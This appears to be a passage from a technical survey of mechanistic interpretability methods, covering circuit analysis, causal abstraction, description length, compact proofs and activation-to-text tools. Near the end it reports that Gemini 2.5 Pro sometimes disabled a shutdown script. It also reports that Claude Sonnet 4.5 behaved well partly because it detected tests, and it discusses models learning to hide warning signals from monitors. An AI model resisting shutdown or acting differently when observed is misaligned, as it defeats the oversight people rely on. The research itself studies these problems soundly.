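|cos(πk(a − b)/7)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

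The sums 0 + 0 and 2 + 5 both equal 0 modulo 7. With k = 1, rotation gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, whereas the pizza method gives it 1 for the first sum and only 0.22 for the second. With k = 2, the pizza method gives it 0.90 for the second sum, so a network can compensate for the low score by using several circles.

These two accounts conflict because they predict different scores when the sum stays fixed and the difference between the numbers changes. At a coarser level, they agree that the model represents numbers on circles and reads the sum from a combination of several circles. The shared abstract algorithm for modular addition mentioned earlier belongs to this coarser level.

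It is harder to say exactly where accounts of addition in language models disagree. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that several models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, and the study of Llama described earlier also found circles. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models combine many neurons that each follow a simple heuristic, such as promoting answers in a certain range. The lookup features described earlier, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, suggest a third account.

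Some of this may be one mechanism described in different units. Consider a neuron that is active when

cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) > 0.85

If a neuron is active exactly when a sum ends in 5, someone studying neurons would call it a heuristic for such sums, while someone studying subspaces would call it one reading of a circle with period 10. Likewise, if a sparse dictionary splits a rotation into separate links, as with the weekdays, those links would look like entries in a lookup table.

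But the accounts still predict different results. If a model adds by rotation, moving one number's point on each circle by the angle that represents 1 should raise the answer by 1, whatever the other number is. If it uses a lookup table, changing the entry for 6 and 9 should affect only sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Neither prediction has yet been tested cleanly across all sums. The test in Llama worked only when the circles were artificially enlarged. The accounts also come from studies of different models, which may add in different ways.

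### A hidden state with a known answer

Researchers can check the testing methods themselves by using data from a process whose variables are known. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a machine with four hidden states. The machine moves between states at random, with fixed probabilities, and emits one of six symbols at each step. In the easy version, the symbols usually reveal the state, and in the hard version they reveal very little about it. All 15 transformers made predictions very close to the best possible.

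The proposed description is that the network tracks the current state. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and estimated from new sequences how often the network moved from one cluster to another. The table gives the divergence of these estimates from the machine's true transition probabilities, where lower is better.

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels |
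|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained network's clusters match the machine well, but an untrained network's clusters match it almost as well. Each symbol nearly identifies the state, so any network that preserves its input will have such clusters. Training makes a clear difference only in the medium version. In the hard version, the clusters are uninformative.

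Interventions gave similar results. X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen state and measured how far the network's prediction diverged from the symbols that state emits. In the medium version, using the right state's average lowered the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188, while using a wrong state's average gave 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong states gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228. Because the network might never produce such an average itself, X also swapped in real activations from other sequences. Swaps between different states changed the predictions more than swaps within a state, but the difference fell from 0.227 in the easy version to 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one.

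In the hard version, a four-state machine produced the data and the network predicts it almost perfectly, but that machine is not a good description of the network. An ideal predictor can't determine the current state from the symbols, so it has to keep a probability for each of the four states. When each symbol gives little information about the state, these probabilities change gradually and needn't form four groups. The variables that generated the data are therefore only candidates for the variables in the network.

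The test is also easier than analyzing a language model, where an analyst would have neither the correct number of states nor the true labels. Here, the clustering started with the correct number of states, and the true labels determined which cluster stood for which state.

### When several circuits fit

More than one algorithm can pass all these tests, as happened with the toy XOR network. Méloux and colleagues found this problem with both of the usual approaches, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start with an algorithm and look for where the network might implement it.

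Larger networks also have this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Separate networks with the same behaviour can also have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In each network, it identified the smallest set of units that carried this variable with a success rate above 90% when swapped. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

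Different circuits may be samples of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of token. Links found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model except the smallest, the links shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

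To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The result also depended on evaluating only the links in each circuit. The more common practice of keeping every outgoing link from the chosen components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences.

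*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so two circuits may not express the same algorithm. To test whether they do, researchers can run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

### When any algorithm fits

The choice of subspace can also let rival algorithms fit the same network. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate coordinates and adds them all in one step. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0) with the source's gives (4, 5, 3), which sums to 12. An algorithm that adds x and y first predicts the same total. Doing the same along (0, 1, 1) gives (1, 6.5, 7.5), which sums to 15, as an algorithm that adds y and z first predicts. Both algorithms get an IIA of 100%, although the network adds neither pair first.

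The problem gets much worse if the search can use nonlinear as well as linear maps from activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations in every layer, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.

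If an activation still identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that the rest of the network turns into that answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, passing the test is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for the indirect object task that checks whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights.

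One of several replies is that a map of this kind has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, the IIA on the new names was low. Testing on new names, templates and lengths is therefore a safeguard, but testing on ordinary held-out pairs is not enough, because the maps passed that test.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to realise a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction when there is reason to think the features are linear. But they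 couldn't justify it in general, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Linear maps don't guarantee a unique algorithm either, as the three-number example shows.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations would do so equally well. That standard is reasonable for editing a particular behaviour, but less satisfactory for working out what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, where two algorithms that agree on every test so far may give different answers. They also discuss stricter criteria, and whether to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Stricter criteria include requiring that unused parts be removable in any combination and preferring shorter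 descriptions.

The most useful response is often to list the rival algorithms and look for a swap on which they give different outputs. The source (4, 5, 9) provided such a swap for x + y and y + z. If no such swap exists among the inputs of interest, the analyst can still claim what the remaining algorithms have in common. For the network that adds three numbers in one step, the analyst could claim that it computes the total, but not that it adds the numbers in a particular order.

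## Choosing how coarse or fine the description should be

An analyst who has chosen units and stated an algorithm still has to decide how much detail to include. A short description of a network is easier to understand and more likely to hold across many inputs, but it leaves more of the network's behaviour unexplained. Adding detail reduces the error but eventually makes the description nearly as long as the list of weights.

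### One network at several levels of detail

The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with the fourth-power loss is small enough that we can compare several descriptions of it directly. It computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons by giving each input a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons. It has 5,000 input weights and 5,000 output weights.

In the simplest description, an input has one weight to every neuron in its codeword and another to the rest. The output matrix is the pseudoinverse of the input matrix, multiplied by a scale factor. Three numbers and the codewords therefore determine all 10,000 weights. The table gives the loss of networks built from this description and from more detailed ones. The sizes assume 32 bits per number.

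| Description | What it has to specify | Approximate size in bits | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed codewords | 3 numbers and a procedure that generates the codewords | 96, plus a short program | 1.12 |
| The trained network's codewords | 3 numbers and 100 codewords | 2,400 | 1.13 |
| Free input weights, computed output weights | 5,001 numbers | 160,000 | 1.05 |
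| All weights | 10,000 numbers | 320,000 | 1.00 |

The length of the second description includes its 100 codewords as well as the three numbers, and the codewords make up most of it. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 neurons out of 50, so specifying a codeword of 5 neurons takes 21 bits, and the 100 codewords together take about 2,300. A network that computes half the ReLUs and ignores the rest has a loss of about 28 on the same scale. Compared with that baseline, the first 2,400 bits lower the loss to 1.13, and the next 158,000 lower it only to 1.05.

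The procedure for designing the codewords starts with a random code in which each input connects to 5 neurons and each neuron to 10 inputs. It then repeatedly picks two connections and exchanges them unless that would increase the codewords' total squared overlap. Without these exchanges, the loss is 1.67, so the description must include the small overlaps.

The designed code is shorter than the trained one and performs slightly better, but it describes the kind of solution that training found rather than this particular network. An analyst can't use it to predict which inputs the network will handle worse if someone ablates the twelfth neuron. That prediction requires the trained codewords, even though including them doesn't lower the loss.

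There may be useful levels of description between 2,400 and 160,000 bits. The weights within codewords vary, and they tend to be lower for neurons that belong to more codewords. The number of codewords a neuron belongs to accounts for about 67% of the variance, and a rule for this would add only one or two numbers to the description. But the rule is incomplete, because the weights varied almost as much when the researchers fitted them individually to a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

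Their results also show how a test can make a simplification look worse than it is. Replacing the trained output matrix with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss to 1.15, but training a network with this constraint from the start gave a loss of only 1.05. Most of the increase in the first test occurred because the input weights had adapted to a slightly different output matrix.

### Description length

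Minimum description length is a general principle from statistics for deciding how much detail to include. It favours the description with the smallest total of

(bits to state the description) + (bits to correct its errors)

A rule is worth including in the description if it saves more bits in recording corrections than it takes to state. For example, if a rule halves the typical error in a number, recording the correction to the same precision takes one bit fewer.

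In the fourth-power network, the input weights have a standard deviation of about 0.11 overall, but only 0.06 within the codewords and 0.01 outside them. Knowing the codewords therefore saves about 3.5 bits on each of the roughly 4,450 weights outside them and 0.9 bits on each of the 550 within them. The total saving is about 16,000 bits, while specifying the codewords takes 2,300. The pseudoinverse rule adds only one number to the description and predicts the output weights with errors about 9% as large as the weights themselves, which saves about another 17,000 bits. Both regularities therefore belong in the description, even if it records every weight.

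This calculation treats an error in any weight as equally important. An analyst who cares about the network's loss has to decide how many extra bits to accept for a given reduction in loss, and the principle doesn't determine that number. The description's length also depends on its language. "Pseudoinverse" is one word to a mathematician, but someone without the concept would need a page of instructions.

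Some methods for splitting weights already use this idea. Braun and colleagues presented attribution-based parameter decomposition as a way to minimise mechanistic description length. VPD's developers group weight pieces using an objective they minimise, which includes the bits needed to name each group.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Compact proofs measure the same trade-off with performance guarantees instead of average losses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer. Its algorithm was to attend more to larger numbers and copy what it attended to. A number n received about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1.

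You can prove how accurate such a model is without understanding it, by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million). An explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because it shows which cases don't need separate checks. For instance, Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on certain related inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the original input. This reduced the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to 64³.

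Even shorter proofs take the worst case for each part of the model separately and add the results, without considering three numbers together. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 models, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
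| Combine separate worst cases, after regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Combine separate worst cases, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

A small example shows the difference between the last two rows. Suppose one part of a model adds 0 to the correct answer's score when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two parts' worst cases guarantees only 0. An analyst who knows that both parts depend on the same number can add their contributions before taking the worst case, which guarantees 10 with almost no extra computation.

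The guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation. Several of the shorter proofs treat the head's attention scores as depending on a single direction. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity directly, whereas most circuit tests measure only accuracy.

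The main obstacle is unexplained noise. Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or averages, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible values. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix behind the attention scores separately. Each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

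Superposition would cause the same problem. In the earlier noise estimate, 64 active features each overlapped with an inactive feature by about 1/32. With random signs, the total error is typically 0.25. If all the signs agreed, it would be 2, far above the 0.5 threshold for treating the feature as present. A proof has to assume the larger error unless it can show that the signs are mixed, which might require checking them one by one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

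Later work tries to generate the proofs automatically. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, which describes all the layers with one dictionary, and bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error from the layer)

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 10.24. With current crosscoders, the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

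Part of the new error occurs because several features act on the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron, measured in absolute values. Penalising the other features during training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a middle layer's reconstructed performance, compared with 10% for ordinary crosscoders. A much stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction.

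*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a narrower guarantee, that a mechanism observed on one input also operates on all inputs within a small distance of it. Its example is a model that has two attention heads and solves a repetition task perfectly. If an analyst prunes the head with the smaller gradient, the model loses the head whose attention follows the repeated token when the input changes. Accuracy on the original inputs doesn't reveal the mistake, but accuracy under attack falls.

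### Whether a circuit describes the task

A circuit for a task should contain mostly the same units from one example to the next and differ from the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani tested for both properties. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of units on each example and defined the task's circuit as the units selected on at least half of the examples.

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to that task. Neuron circuits were task-specific, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's. But they varied from example to example, and almost no neuron appeared on at least 85% of a task's examples.

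Learned features are as fine as neurons and often have clearer meanings. But when Li and Subramani tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. This result covers one model and one family of dictionaries, but it suggests that a better label for each unit doesn't solve the problem.

The coarse circuits overlapped largely because of MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Excluding the components that two circuits shared didn't isolate a task either. Ablating the remaining components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

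The scoring method had a large effect on the circuits found. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits that shared 23% of their combined units, while one of these methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits that shared 56%. Overlap between published circuits for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model solves them in the same way.

### Why faithfulness scores change with the ablation

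Li and Subramani set ablated units to zero in their main experiments, then repeated the experiments with the units set to average values and reached the same conclusions. The accuracy drops from the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons under the main scoring method, although the neuron circuits' advantage on their own tasks grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

Faithfulness scores can vary widely with the ablation method, as they did for the indirect object circuit. One reason is that the usual formula uses a fully ablated model as its baseline. It divides the circuit's improvement over that baseline by the original model's improvement over it. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the original model and 3 for the circuit. The circuit scores 75% if the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0, 50% if it is 2, and 88% if it is −4. In practice, changing the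 ablation method would also change the circuit's logit difference.

The choice of reference inputs also affects how much the circuit has to describe. Averages over a task's own prompts keep whatever those prompts share, so the circuit only has to describe how the model solves the task once it has recognised it. With averages over ordinary training text, the circuit must also describe how the model recognises the task. OpenAI's researchers used this stricter test for their weight-sparse transformers.

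Comparing a coarse circuit with a fine one is meaningful only if both are tested with the same ablation, reference inputs and measure of success. Even then, a circuit can do well under ordinary ablation but fail an adversarial test, as the six-piece graph for "The princess lost" did.

### Matching the description to its use

The table compares the five kinds of unit, with measured examples of their size.

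| Unit | Example of size | What it reproduces | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 26 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small | The route that information takes | What passes along each link, and what is specific to the task |
| Learned features | 88 to 235 active features per token in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders | Steps with readable labels on one prompt | Why heads attend where they do, and whatever is in the error nodes |
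| Subspaces | 1 dimension for a position signal, 6 for a character count | The values of one variable, and sometimes the operation on it | Most of the circuit around that variable |
| Weight pieces | About 205 per token in a model with 67 million parameters | The output, even when unused pieces return at random | Some adversarial combinations, and how neurons combine the pieces |
| Neurons | About 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | The original model's behaviour on the task | A manageable set of links, and what neurons do together |

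The number of units in a description is a poor measure of how much it leaves unexplained. Naming a head in a diagram does not explain its weights, and the 26 heads contain about 5.1 million weights, compared with about 2.5 million in the 200 neurons.

To predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, an analyst usually wants the coarsest description that still includes the relevant variable. For example, researchers described a weight-sparse model as estimating bracket depth from an average, and used this one-sentence description to correctly predict that it would make mistakes on long lists. They could not have predicted this from a list of the neurons involved without first working out what those neurons compute together.

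**Editing.** An edit needs a unit that other behaviours don't depend on, which rules out most heads and MLP layers. Neurons and weight pieces are better candidates. But Li and Subramani cite evidence that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't reliably show where to edit it. In the emoticon experiment, VPD also had no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning with enough examples, so it is worth comparing the two methods.

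**Monitoring.** A monitor needs one quantity that can be measured on every input with little compute and a known error rate, so the description can leave most of the model unexplained. The best quantity isn't necessarily an interpretable one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected classifiers that use a few SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was mostly false.

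A guarantee has to limit the effect of everything left out of the description, so the description needs the most detail where a human reader would most like to skip it. So far, guarantees that cover all inputs exist only for very small models and simple tasks.

### The dispute over complete accounts

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a description of the whole network. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from that goal. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", but that partial understanding had already proved useful.

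Their experience with SAEs was a major reason. In 2024 they measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed activations. They later realised they didn't know what a smaller but nonzero error would let anyone do. They now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they added a sentence saying shutdown came first, the model always complied. This explanation is extremely coarse, but it answered their question, and a circuit-level explanation might not have been better.

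A second example did require access to the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this detection, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than a direction found by a simpler method.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their text less useful for catching problems. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, which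 often requires finding out what a model was representing when it acted.

Researchers who argue for complete accounts think that partial methods will stop working. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by a researcher on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few of its values. Each printout gives a little information, so a programmer can keep a wrong assumption for a long time, whereas a proper debugger exposes many at once. The researcher also argues that knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to foresee when a different kind of model will break it.

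The essay cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. Each head in the indirect object circuit has 64 channels, whereas in weight-sparse models about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favours the newer work, because the weight-sparse models were trained to have simple circuits. The essay acknowledges this, and also that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits.

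In the discussion below the essay, a sceptic replied that no person could keep in mind all the detail a large model has learned. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Settling for a well-supported answer is much the same as what the pragmatists do, and self-repair and negative heads make even that difficult.

A supporter answered that partial methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, they may teach it to hide the signal, whereas a fuller account could let them correct the cause. The supporter also expected AI systems to do much of the work. That now seems the most plausible route to a full account, since research agents already describe neurons automatically and Cammarata expects maps of whole networks to become feasible. But describing every neuron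 would still leave the connections between neurons, and their combinations, unexplained.

Another commenter asked whether every small group of inputs could have a good explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Nobody has settled this. If so, we would expect neuron circuits to change from example to example, and they do, but unreliable scoring methods could produce the same result. If no single explanation covers all inputs, an analyst might do better to publish several local algorithms and state where each applies than to merge them into one.

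Based on these results, I think complete accounts of the largest models are currently out of reach, and a question about one behaviour usually doesn't require a complete account. But describing only the parts someone chose to study can't establish that a model contains no harmful mechanism anywhere.

### Reading a model's state as text

Some tools skip circuits and translate an activation vector directly into words. A natural language autoencoder does this with two language models. One writes a description of the vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the vector. An ordinary autoencoder has the same structure but uses a list of numbers in place of the description.

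The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The two models could come to use a phrase in a way that helps the second model but misleads a human reader. The first model might also add plausible details that the original model isn't using. An analyst can test a statement by changing it in the description, reconstructing a vector from each version, and adding the difference between the two vectors to the original model's activation. If the original model was using that information, its behaviour should change accordingly.

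The Jacobian lens gives a list of tokens instead of a paragraph. It extends the logit lens, which ignores everything that later layers would do. The Jacobian lens estimates their effect with a matrix J of derivatives, averaged over many contexts, which describes how a small change at one layer alters the final vector. Leaving out normalisation, the token scores are

scores = W_U J h

where h is the stream at that layer and W_U is the unembedding. Suppose h is (1, 0), and "Rome" has the unembedding vector (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 0. If later layers on average add half of the first coordinate to the second, the Jacobian lens gives it 0.5.

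Because J is an average, the lens can miss an effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others. The lens also reads the residual stream linearly, so overlapping features interfere with it as they do with a probe. Neither tool shows which heads or neurons produced the information, or whether a particular later component reads it.

Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. For someone building an algorithm-level model, these tools are most immediately useful for suggesting a variable and a layer where an intervention could test it.
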